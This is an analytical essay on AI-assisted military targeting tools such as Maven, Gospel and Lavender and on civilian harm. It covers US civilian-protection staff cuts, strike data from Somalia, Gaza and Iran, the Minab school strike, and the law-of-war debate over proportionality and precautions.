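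Viveros Álvarez calls this combination of speed and scale "mass production targeting" and argues that even a low margin of error would put thousands of civilian lives at risk. Her point about scale is sound, but it does not show that total civilian harm would be higher than without AI. That depends on how many strikes the force would have carried out by older methods and how often those went wrong.

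Believing that strikes are precise can also lead commanders to approve more of them. Suppose a force avoids a crowded district because it expects 0.8 civilian casualties per strike there. New tools halve the estimate to 0.4, and a commander who finds this acceptable approves 100 strikes. Each strike is safer than it would have been before, but together they cause 40 civilian casualties in a district the force had avoided. If the tools are less accurate than the commander believes, the number will be higher.

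Software can increase civilian harm in any of these ways even if it is lawful in itself. Assaad and Dorsey think that Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems could in principle pass a weapons review under Article 36. They are more concerned with how forces use the systems, especially the volume of targets they generate. They also warn that a tool's purpose can change after its review. Project Maven was first used to analyse video, and operators later used it in targeting. A reviewer who had approved it for watching drone footage would not have considered the effects of using it to help produce hundreds of targets a day. Assaad and Dorsey still accept that AI could improve humanitarian outcomes if armed forces constrained it properly.

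### Where the saved time goes

Whether faster targeting helps or harms civilians depends largely on what commanders do with the time it saves. A hypothetical targeting team has 1,000 staff hours a week. Each target takes eight hours of collecting information and two hours of checking, so the team can prepare 100 targets a week. Software then cuts the collecting to half an hour per target. The table is based on the assumptions that every target leads to one strike and that harm per strike was 0.4 before the software was introduced.

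| Use of the saved time | Checking per target | Targets a week | Harm per strike that keeps the total at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 2 hours | 100 | 0.4 |
| All of it goes to checking | 9.5 hours | 100 | 0.4 |
| Same checking, more targets | 2 hours | 400 | 0.1 |
| Less checking, many more targets | 30 minutes | 1,000 | 0.04 |

If all the saved time goes to checking, any improvement in harm per strike reduces the total. If the team instead prepares 1,000 targets, it must cut harm per strike by 90% to keep total harm from rising, with a quarter of the original checking time per target. Very good software might make that possible, but it is a lot to ask. If the team prepares 150 targets, with about six hours of checking each, it needs to cut harm per strike by only a third.

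A commander whose superiors praise the number of targets struck has a reason to use the time saved by faster targeting to strike more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. This may not look like a decision, because staff may just take the next recommendation whenever they finish one. An armed force that wanted the saved time to go to more careful checks would probably have to set a minimum amount of checking per target or limit how many recommendations a team accepts in a shift.

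A casualty limit on each strike does not restrain the number of strikes, so a force could also keep a running total and require a senior officer's approval once the forecasts for a week reached, say, 40 casualties. Staff might then treat 40 as an allowance to use up. It also matters who sets the limits, since an officer responsible for producing targets may be tempted to set them high.

Forecasts and limits can improve only if someone finds out what the strikes did. The article in Foreign Policy In Focus goes further and proposes a "civilian stop rule". The rule is partly modelled on a software engineering practice in which a team halts new releases once a service has failed too often. If there were credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the armed force would temporarily suspend the tool in comparable missions. An independent review and a public explanation of the tool's role would follow.

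Critics could object that an enemy might fabricate incidents to get a useful tool suspended, or that staff would fall back on older methods that endanger civilians more. The proposal partly addresses the first objection by requiring credible evidence. But the rule would need a staff of investigators with access to military records to judge quickly whether the evidence is credible.

### American civilian-harm staff and policy since 2025

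Until early 2025, the United States was building a staff to help reduce civilian harm. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, with 133 actions under 11 objectives, to be finished by the end of September 2025. The plan placed specialists in the major commands and called for a database of civilian-harm incidents. Some of the specialists served as a "red team" to challenge proposed strikes. Separately, a law requires the Pentagon to run a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

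The plan had some problems before the Trump administration took office. The DoD Inspector General (2026) found that hiring was slow and that the steering committee did not say which offices were responsible for which actions until December 2024. Even so, by February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the rest.

That month the acting head of policy and the Secretary of the Army separately proposed eliminating the center or cutting it sharply. The Army also recommended abolishing the action plan and the Pentagon's civilian-harm policy. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked commanders to choose among cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the program. Nine commanders chose the 65% cut,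 the mildest option, and two rejected all three. Central Command warned in a memo of "an increased risk of target misidentification". General Kurilla, then head of Central Command, was among those who appealed to Hegseth to keep the program.

In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires the center. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but most of the staff had gone. Turse reports that the center shrank from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. ProPublica reports that the whole program had just under 200 people before the cuts and about two dozen, some of them part-time, when the war with Iran began. The original team at Central Command had 16 people according to ProPublica and 10 according to Turse, but both report that one person remained.

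The Pentagon says it is reviewing the structure and will integrate civilian-harm work into the combatant commands, according to a summary of a Politico report by the Czech site natoaktual.cz. That is hard to reconcile with a team of one at the command running the war in Iran. An official at another, unnamed command told the inspector general that the command had largely shed its civilian-harm staff and functions by March 2025. Civilian-harm specialists did not check every target, but at the Iran campaign's average of about 340 targets a day, one person working eight hours would have had less than a minute and a half for each.

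The cuts also reduced what the Pentagon can learn after a strike. The Army stopped funding the incident database, which had been on track for first use on 1 October 2025. In May 2026 the top commander for the war in Iran dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said that the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) notes that the database could have done this. Officials told Turse that the center's remaining staff are not allowed to investigate major incidents, including the Minab strike.

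A less visible failure is in how staff express doubt. One action in the plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the terms for levels of certainty across operations and intelligence. The inspector general found that the Joint Staff's work might not achieve this standardisation, and the Joint Staff disputed the finding. Without common terms, a commander may read an analyst's "probable" as "confirmed", and software that relays the assessment faster will not correct the mistake.

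The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives and "may not comply" with its own civilian-harm policy, which federal law requires it to have. A commentary in Just Security says the report reveals violations of both the policy and the law. The Pentagon's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, did not accept the recommendation to draw up a plan for complying with the law. The Joint Staff's vice director maintained that the department was still meeting its legal duties but, according to the inspector general, supplied no new evidence.

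It is much harder to say how many casualties the program would have prevented. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict told Turse that the center had "minimal time to show value" before the cuts. The commanders who gave warnings have no obvious reason to favour a needless check on their own operations, but their warnings are informed judgements, not measurements. The Brennan Center adds that the Pentagon has also sharply cut its testing of major weapons systems, which will make it harder to tell whether AI tools work as promised.

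In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size, and moving the center from the Army to the Joint Staff. ProPublica reported that commanders supported the idea, but in July two defense officials told Turse that the center still had nine people. In September a multinational group on civilian protection that the United States had helped to found met at NATO headquarters. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that no American delegation would attend.

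The House Armed Services Committee's defense bill for fiscal year 2027 would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to systems that materially influence target development, the choice of weapons and recommendations to attack. It would not require the Pentagon to suspend a system after a strike that killed many civilians.

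## What recent wars show about AI targeting and civilian harm

An investigator who wants to know whether AI has changed civilian harm per strike needs counts of strikes and civilian casualties, and a record of which strikes involved AI. Armed forces usually keep that record secret. Most of the evidence from recent wars therefore comes from comparing totals before and after a tool was introduced, and the rest comes from a few strikes that journalists and investigators have examined closely.

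### Somalia before and after Maven

According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the American military brought the programme's detection software to Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Developers had trained the models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compared civilian harm before and after that month. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the analysis, *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and cover all strikes that Airwars attributes to American forces.

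| Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times as many |
| Civilian deaths (minimum) | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times as many |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | up 32% |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 | |

At the earlier death rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By that estimate, about 35 of the 54 additional deaths came from the larger number of strikes and about 19 from a higher death rate. The rates exclude the injured because Bot Mutiny gives their number only for the earlier period (eight).

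Chance could explain the higher rate. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians, compared with about 31 of 153 (one in five). If the strikes were independent, the 95% interval for the change in the share that harmed civilians would run from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 17.

The rules also changed earlier in 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. The administration loosened this requirement and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Shabibi also mentions heavier use of private contractors. The new rules applied for about eight of the 24 months in the "before" period, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the old rules from the new ones either.

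The timing of the increase suggests that the rules contributed more than Maven did. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after Trump's declaration, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. That was more than in the previous five years combined, and most of the strikes came before Maven arrived. Amnesty counted 47 strikes in 2018, Maven's first full year. The monthly average barely changed, from about 3.8 between April and December 2017 to 3.9 in 2018. Strikes then averaged 12 a month in the first two months of 2019. Maven may have contributed to that jump, but so may the supply of aircraft or the course of the fighting.

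Strike counts from later years also suggest that political decisions determine how often strikes happen. The Nation's *Trump's Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault* cites the think tank New America, which counted 219 strikes in Trump's first term, 51 in Biden's four years and at least 190 in less than a year and a half of Trump's second term. Maven became more capable over this period, yet the number of strikes fell by about three-quarters and then rose again.

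A different baseline reverses the result for deaths per strike. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an older Airwars comparison between Trump's first term and the Bush and Obama years. It lists 276 strikes and ground operations with at least 134 alleged civilian deaths under Trump, and 67 with at least 59 under Bush and Obama. Deaths per operation fell from 0.88 to 0.49, although total deaths more than doubled. These figures do not show that Maven saved lives, because they include ground raids and allegations of varying quality, and Trump's term began almost a year before Maven arrived.

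All these death counts are uncertain. In February 2020, US Africa Command (AFRICOM) admitted to killing two civilians in more than a decade of operations in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2020). The official total later rose to five, while Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* counted 91 to 167 credibly reported civilian deaths since 2007. Defense One's *The Hidden Damage of Trump's Secret War in Somalia* (2019) describes a disputed drone strike in the village of Illimey in early December 2017, close to Maven's arrival. Witnesses said the strike killed five civilians, and AFRICOM released no record of it. If Airwars included those five deaths in the later period, moving them to the earlier one would cut the increase in deaths from 3.2 times to 2.5 times.

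Shabibi finds no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm in Somalia or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that modest conclusion, although looser rules could have hidden a benefit from Maven. They are much weaker evidence that Maven increased civilian harm, and Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed.

### Barisha and al-Qaim

A single strike can show more about a tool's role than these totals do. In October 2019 American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

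Barakat, a farm labourer, was in the vehicle with two friends, on the way home from work at an olive press. The attack killed the friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The military rejected Barakat's claim and has never released the results of a second review. Shabibi cites Manson's book for Maven's role and interviews with NPR for Barakat's story.

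If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. Someone still had to decide whether the people inside were fighters, which the detection could not show. Manson reports that Maven's first models were less than 30% accurate in unfamiliar terrain, but better accuracy would not have helped Barakat, since a perfect detector would also have found his vehicle. The tool contributed by bringing three civilians to the attention of a commander who had little time to find out who they were.

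It is often impossible to establish whether AI was used in a strike. One night in February 2024, American forces carried out 85 strikes on Iranian-backed groups in Iraq and Syria. One of them killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Weeks later, a senior official said AI had helped identify targets for the strikes. The Independent's *'We want to use it for everything'* (2026), reporting on a joint investigation with Airwars, calls al-Rawi the first civilian known to have died in strikes that officials acknowledged as AI-assisted. According to Press.lv's *Проект Maven*, the military accepted that the strike had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. But Central Command told the investigators it did not know whether it had used AI for that strike. If that is true, the military could not say how often its AI-assisted strikes kill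 civilians.

### Gaza and the limits on civilian deaths

In Gaza the Israeli military used AI tools on a much larger scale, while loosening its rules and bombing far more heavily than in earlier wars. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that Israel had once found about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, and that in the May 2021 war a machine produced 100 a day. That machine, Gospel, proposes buildings as targets.

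The most specific claims about Lavender, which scores people, come from the April 2024 +972 Magazine report that also started the dispute over 20-second reviews. Anonymous intelligence officers told the magazine that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected fighters, and that the army approved its use after checking a sample and finding it right about 90% of the time. They said commanders allowed strikes expected to kill 15 or 20 civilians when the target was one junior fighter, and in several cases more than 100 when the target was a senior commander.

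The Israeli military rejected much of this. It told the *Guardian* that the system is a database that helps analysts cross-check intelligence, and that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. It has not published test results or strike records that would let outsiders check either version.

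If the magazine's figures are correct, Lavender's error rate would matter less than the number of civilian deaths permitted per strike. In 1,000 strikes on people Lavender had flagged, a 10% error rate would mean about 100 attacks on the wrong person, while a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would allow up to 15,000 bystanders to be killed. Many strikes will have killed fewer people than the limit allowed, but eliminating Lavender's errors would not have lowered the limit.

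Reporting that does not depend on Lavender also describes looser limits on civilian harm. In December 2024 the *New York Times* reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas-led attack on Israel began, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike, even when the target was a low-ranking fighter. In earlier wars in Gaza, officers often had to conclude that no civilian would be hurt, and a limit above five civilians was rare. The Israeli military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had continued to follow the law.

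Three Gaza wars allow a rough comparison. For 2014, a UN commission of inquiry reported 1,462 civilian deaths and more than 6,000 airstrikes. For May 2021, the UN human rights office counted about 130 civilians killed by Israeli forces, and the Israeli military said it had hit about 1,500 targets. For October 2023, Airwars documented at least 5,139 civilian deaths, and the military said on 1 November that it had hit about 11,000 targets.

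| War or period | AI target production | Civilian deaths | Airstrikes or targets hit | Deaths per airstrike or target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–August 2014 | None reported | 1,462 | More than 6,000 | About 0.24 |
| May 2021 | Gospel | About 130 | About 1,500 | About 0.09 |
| 7–31 October 2023 | Gospel, reportedly Lavender | At least 5,139 | About 11,000 | About 0.47 |

Israel used Gospel in both 2021 and 2023, yet the rate was about five times as high in 2023, so the use of AI alone cannot explain the higher rate. Between the two wars, Israel also changed its rules, the size of its bombs, its warnings to residents and its aims, and Lavender may have been new in 2023. The rates are approximate because a target may take several strikes to destroy, and ground fighting and artillery caused some of the deaths in 2014.

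Permissive rules could have produced a very high death toll without AI, as they have in many older bombing campaigns. But a rule allowing up to 20 civilian deaths per junior fighter has much more effect when an army has a long list of junior fighters and their home addresses. If analysts can name 500 such people, the rule applies to at most 500 strikes, but if software supplies 37,000 names, it can apply to thousands. The rules and the software may therefore have multiplied each other's effects, in which case it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the deaths each caused.

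The civilian share of the dead is also disputed. The Gaza health ministry's count, which does not separate civilians from fighters, passed 70,000 in late November 2025. In August 2025 the *Guardian*, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call reported on an Israeli military intelligence database. As of May 2025 it listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, when the ministry's total was about 53,000. If those were the only fighters killed, 83% of the dead were civilians. The military disputed the figures in the report. Israeli officials have claimed about 20,000 dead fighters, which would make the civilian share 62%.

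The 83% estimate may be too high because the database leaves out fighters whom Israel could not name. Israel has not published a list of names to support its larger claim. Neither figure separates deaths in strikes recommended by Gospel or Lavender from deaths in other attacks, so even an agreed civilian share would not measure the tools' effect on civilian deaths.

### Strikes and casualties in Iran

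The American campaign in Iran is the largest known use of an AI targeting platform by the United States. Brian Hudson, writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, cites a Reuters report that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes. "Supported" can mean anything from displaying a map to proposing the target, so readers cannot tell from the figure how many targets the software found.

Estimates of the civilian toll are incomplete. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* reports that at least 1,332 Iranian civilians had died by 6 March, a week into the war, when the United States had struck more than 3,000 targets. The resulting ratio of 0.44 deaths per target is not an American rate, because Israel was also bombing Iran that week and the article does not separate the deaths each country caused.

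No earlier campaign offers a good comparison. The Pentagon had also cut most of its civilian-protection staff before the war, and the administration ordered an overwhelming first assault. Any of these changes could have caused a high death rate, and choosing remote targets might have caused a low one.

### How a school in Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Counts of the dead differ. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media reported 168 in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026). Drop Site News later interviewed teachers, parents and first responders and counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on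 Iranian school* (2026). Bloomberg reported more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children.

The most detailed account of the cause comes from Bloomberg, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials about the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* summarises it. The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound. By 2017 walls and separate entrances divided it from the base, and a 2018 satellite image showed a football pitch and play markings. American analysts noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard Corps facility.

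NDTV also cites a *New York Times* report that targeting staff used seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account, since imagery that old would date from about 2019, after the pitch had appeared. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it showed signs of a school that nobody recognised.

The original mistake was therefore in a record that people had failed to correct. In March, a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also traced the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school by itself.

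The software may still have contributed. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir, which supplies the software, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding its deficiencies, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir may be describing its product correctly, but if staff believed the software checked the data while Palantir believed this was the staff's job, nobody was checking it.

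A CNN report from July complicates this account. Three sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both reports could be correct if the platform warned that a record was old but staff assumed that Maven would also detect a contradiction in its content. If many targets carried the same warning, staff with a deadline would have struggled to tell which ones to check first.

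Staff had to reassess and approve more than a thousand potential targets. Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* quotes Bloomberg's finding that they matched and checked targets in days, when the same work had taken weeks or months in earlier conflicts.

An attack planned without AI could have gone wrong in the same way, as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade did. Maven most plausibly contributed indirectly, by making it easier to carry out the administration's order to attack on that scale. Without Maven, staff probably could not have prepared a thousand targets for the first day, so planners would have had to postpone some or work from a shorter list. It is unknown whether the school would have been on the shorter list.

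### Whether AI could have caught the error

Defenders of AI targeting can reasonably argue that Minab needed more automation. The 2018 satellite image, the analysts' notes from 2019 and the school's own website all contradicted the target record, and computers are good at comparing records. A source told Bloomberg that after the attack came to light, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers might have missed.

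That Palantir could add such tools so soon suggests that the Pentagon could have had them before the war if it had made them a priority. This strengthens the case for protective software, but it also means that an advanced targeting platform did not necessarily include it. Nobody has published a test of the new tools. The Vals experiment described earlier gives some reason for caution, because several general-purpose models marked this same school as a target even when given recent images that showed the wall. A tool that compares written records might do better if it can access them, but the 2019 notes were in a system that was not connected to the targeting database.

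An alert would also need to be enforced. If CNN's sources are right, officials had already skipped warnings to check old data. A better design would have blocked approval until someone recorded the date of the latest image and what it showed. At five minutes each, checking a thousand targets would have taken more than 80 hours of work, which ten people could have finished in a day.

### Findings on Minab

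Legal judgements of the strike focus on the checks rather than the software. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. A UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires.

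The Pentagon's preliminary inquiry found in March that the United States was responsible for the strike, but the full report was still unpublished in October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites officials who said that the report had been nearly complete for several months and that Hegseth's advisers wanted to hold it until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that a separate intelligence review was also late. The House defense bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee the final report within 30 days of completing it. Until the report is published, the available accounts of Maven's role in the strike come from anonymous officials and a company defending its product.

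### The search for a case of prevented harm

No published account of these wars identifies a strike that was stopped because an AI tool found civilians whom people had missed. The closest is Palantir's description, in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, of what its software can do. The company says the software can check the area around a target against the no-strike list and other data, with the user choosing the radius, the data and the number of checks. Palantir accepts that the no-strike list can be out of date and suggests adding phone locations, news reports and recent social media pictures.

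Such checks could well have saved lives, but the article describes the functions without giving results. The user sets the checks, so a commander in a hurry could choose a small radius and a single check. Palantir's statement to Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war is the same kind of supplier's claim.

Prevented harm is hard to see from outside, because a cancelled strike leaves no crater or victims to report. The lack of public cases is therefore weak evidence that none exist. Armed forces could produce evidence by recording each cancelled strike, the warning that led to it, and what a later check found at the site. They also have an obvious interest in publishing good examples, with secret details removed, so the absence of any is somewhat stronger evidence than it would otherwise be.

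### What before-and-after comparisons leave out

Before-and-after figures give the combined effect of everything that changed between two periods. One way to isolate a tool's effect is to compare the results with those from a place where the rules changed in the same way but the tool was not introduced. Parts of Yemen might serve as a comparison for Somalia because they also became an area of active hostilities in 2017, but the public does not know whether Maven supported strikes in Yemen. Iraq and Syria cannot serve as comparisons because the software arrived there in the same month as in Somalia.

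A fair comparison also needs enough strikes. Suppose civilians are harmed in 20% of strikes without a tool and 15% of strikes with it. A researcher would need about 900 strikes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Airwars had data on 217 strikes in Somalia across both periods. There were 13,500 strikes in Iran, but Maven supported nearly all of them, so there are almost no strikes without it for comparison.

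Armed forces could fill much of this gap from their own records. At a minimum, they would record whether AI was used in a strike and at which step, which Central Command could not say about the strike that killed al-Rawi. An investigator would also need the software version, the on-screen output, the date of the underlying intelligence, the time each reviewer spent and the casualty limit in force. For Minab, such a log would show whether Maven had generated the target or only displayed it, and who had dismissed the warnings about the age of the target data.

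The log would have to include recommendations that reviewers rejected and targets that staff had found without AI. Otherwise nobody could tell whether a tool had added strikes or only proposed ones that would have happened without it. If Gospel proposed a building that analysts already planned to bomb, it mainly saved them time, but if they would never have found the building, the deaths there should be counted among the tool's effects.

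Comparing civilian harm from strikes with and without AI would require equally thorough casualty investigations for both. AFRICOM accepts responsibility only when a preponderance of the evidence supports a claim, meaning that more evidence supports it than contradicts it. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* reports that the command used this standard in 2026 when it declined to attribute 10 to 12 reported civilian deaths near the Somali town of Jamaame to American strikes the previous November. AFRICOM did not say whether it had interviewed survivors or hospital staff. An army that rarely visits strike sites or speaks to witnesses will record few civilian deaths whatever tool it uses, so a comparison based only on its own count could make a dangerous tool look safe.

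## How the law's humanitarian purpose bears on speed and efficiency

Even if an armed force kept all these records and they showed that a targeting tool made each strike safer for civilians, lawyers would still disagree about whether the force had to use the tool and whether it could use the time saved to carry out more strikes. The treaty does not settle either point, so the answers depend partly on one's view of the law's purpose.

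### Results, balance and recognition

On one view, the law exists to reduce suffering, so methods of war should be judged by their results. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned small explosive projectiles, the signatory states said that the progress of civilisation should alleviate the calamities of war as much as possible. The Lieber Code of 1863, the Union army's rules in the American Civil War, had linked humanity to speed with the words "Sharp wars are brief." If that view is right, software that ends a war sooner is humane even if it makes no single strike safer.

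But the Lieber Code also allowed troops to starve the enemy, "armed or unarmed", to hasten surrender. Article 54 of Additional Protocol I now forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare, so states have already refused to accept a shorter war as an excuse for one especially harmful method. Anyone who judges targeting tools by results should give more weight to casualties that investigators can count than to a general's forecast that the war will end sooner.

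Michael Schmitt, an American scholar of the law of war, argued in a 2010 article that each rule already contains the balance that states struck between military necessity and humanity. A critic therefore cannot add a prohibition because it would be more humane, just as a commander cannot plead necessity to escape a rule. On this view, speed is a legitimate military interest that gives way only where a rule requires it. One difficulty with this view is that states had little reason to limit the number of strikes when they agreed the main rules in 1977, because the labour of preparing targets already limited it.

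A third view is that someone must recognise the people under attack as human beings. Its supporters often cite the Martens clause, first adopted in 1899 and repeated in Article 1 of the Protocol, which keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" in cases that no treaty covers. Lawyers disagree about how much the clause adds. Some use it to interpret every unclear rule, while others think humanity inspired the rules but has no separate legal force.

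Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz make a moral version of the argument in *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023). They warn that autonomous weapons encourage systematic killing, in which attackers process people as objects, and that this degrades the killers as well as the victims. They have since extended the argument to AI targeting with a person in the loop. Such a process might lose the kind of restraint George Orwell showed in the Spanish Civil War, because a risk score leaves out the kind of detail that prompted it. The law allowed Orwell to shoot an enemy soldier who was running along a trench holding up his trousers, but he declined because he saw a fellow creature.

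Recognition can't be a strict legal requirement for every attack, since artillery crews have always fired at people they never see. It also doesn't guarantee restraint, because soldiers have murdered civilians at close range. A more modest requirement would be that someone with the power to stop an attack has looked for facts about the particular person or place targeted that might be reasons to spare them.

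### A duty to use safer tools

Article 57 requires feasible precautions. A protocol on mines to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts particular weapons, defines these as precautions that are practicable or practically possible, considering both humanitarian and military circumstances. Lawyers have applied this idea to precision-guided bombs. They usually conclude that no rule obliges a state to buy them, but that a commander who has them must use them where this is feasible and would spare civilians.

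The same reasoning applies to AI. Suppose a program can check live video for people near the warehouse, takes four minutes, and has cut civilian harm by a quarter in tests under similar conditions. If the commander has the program and the rockets are not about to move, refusing to run it looks like a breach of Article 57. If only another command has it, whether failing to use it is a breach depends on how easily staff could send the video there. If the state never bought it, Article 57 probably does not apply to that budget decision. Someone who judges by results would object that the state spent its money on finding targets faster when a cheap program could have saved lives, but on Schmitt's view that objection concerns policy rather than law.

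A program that scores people is a harder case. Suppose that, among 1,000 recommendations, analysts working alone would wrongly approve 20 civilians as targets and the program would wrongly approve 10. If only results matter, the program should decide, as long as the force does not then carry out more strikes. Someone who insists on human recognition would keep the analysts in charge and have to accept ten more civilian deaths.

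The force could use both human judgement and the decision tool. If their errors were unrelated, the force would mistake fewer civilians for fighters by requiring both to agree than by relying on either alone, though it would take longer and miss more fighters. The choice between fewer deaths and a human decision is therefore hardest to avoid when there is no time to use both.

Even a clear duty to use protective software would not oblige a force to use the platform's other functions. It could use software to check for people near a warehouse without also using it to propose the warehouse as a target.

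The word "demonstrably" also matters. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, argues that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it. It also argues that using a system whose effects the attacker cannot anticipate breaks the rules whether or not any civilian is harmed. There is good reason not to judge by results alone, because an untested tool may have harmed nobody so far only by luck. A duty to use a tool would therefore depend on relevant tests, and an army could avoid the duty by never testing. If the duty of constant care for civilians applies at headquarters, it should include finding out whether a promising protective tool works.

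### Many proportionate strikes

Commanders judge proportionality one attack at a time. If each of 1,000 strikes is expected to kill two civilians and each offers enough military advantage to justify those deaths, all 1,000 can be lawful. Article 51 does not require anyone to compare the 2,000 deaths with what the campaign achieved.

A judgement can cover more than a single bomb. When they ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom and several other states declared that military advantage means the advantage from an attack considered as a whole, not from isolated parts of it. This helps attackers, but to be consistent they must also count the harm from the attack as a whole.

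Suppose the enemy has 5,000 rockets, spread equally among 100 warehouses, and can fire only 1,000 of them before the war ends. Destroying one warehouse does not reduce the number fired, because the enemy still has more rockets than it can fire. Each strike reduces that number only from the 81st warehouse onwards. A commander could defend the first strike by pointing to the plan to destroy all 100 warehouses, which would prevent 1,000 rocket attacks. But if each strike is expected to kill four civilians, the commander must weigh those 1,000 attacks against the 400 deaths expected from the whole plan, not just the four expected from the first strike.

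The military advantage of striking a type of target can also fall during a campaign. Once the enemy has lost all its launchers, the remaining warehouses matter much less, and a value that staff entered on the first day will overstate the gain from striking the next one. Fast targeting makes it more important to update these values. The fall in advantage can reduce the number of lawful strikes, but it does not set a limit on the total.

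The Yugoslavia tribunal came closer to a cumulative rule in its *Kupreškić* judgment of January 2000. The judges suggested, relying partly on the Martens clause, that repeated attacks in the grey area between lawful and unlawful might together break the law by endangering civilians excessively. Later that year, a committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia called the passage progressive but ambiguous. It concluded that lawful attacks do not become a crime merely by accumulating, and read the judges as calling for an overall comparison of civilian victims with the campaign's goals. The idea remains a weak basis for limiting strikes, partly because the case concerned a massacre in a village and the judges did not need the idea to decide it.

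The duty of constant care may reach further because Article 57 requires it "in the conduct of military operations", a wider term than "attack". The ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol includes in that term movements, manoeuvres and other activities by armed forces with a view to combat. On that reading, the duty covers a headquarters when it chooses how many targets to prepare each day, how many reviewers to assign and what score puts a person on the list. The duty applies less clearly to a contractor who designs the software years before a war, although the state's weapons review may cover that stage.

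It is also uncertain what constant care requires of a headquarters. A commander who learns that old records have caused several wrong strikes should probably slow down or check the remaining records, because continuing at the same pace would show no care for the people next on the list. But constant care governs how the force behaves and sets no limit on the number of deaths, so it does not forbid a 1,001st strike once the commander has corrected the records and staff have verified the target.

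The law on going to war separately limits a state acting in self-defence to force that is necessary and proportionate to that purpose. Many lawyers think this limit applies throughout the war. A whole campaign could be excessive under it, but it binds the state's leaders more than its targeting staff and does not require civilian deaths to be weighed for each strike.

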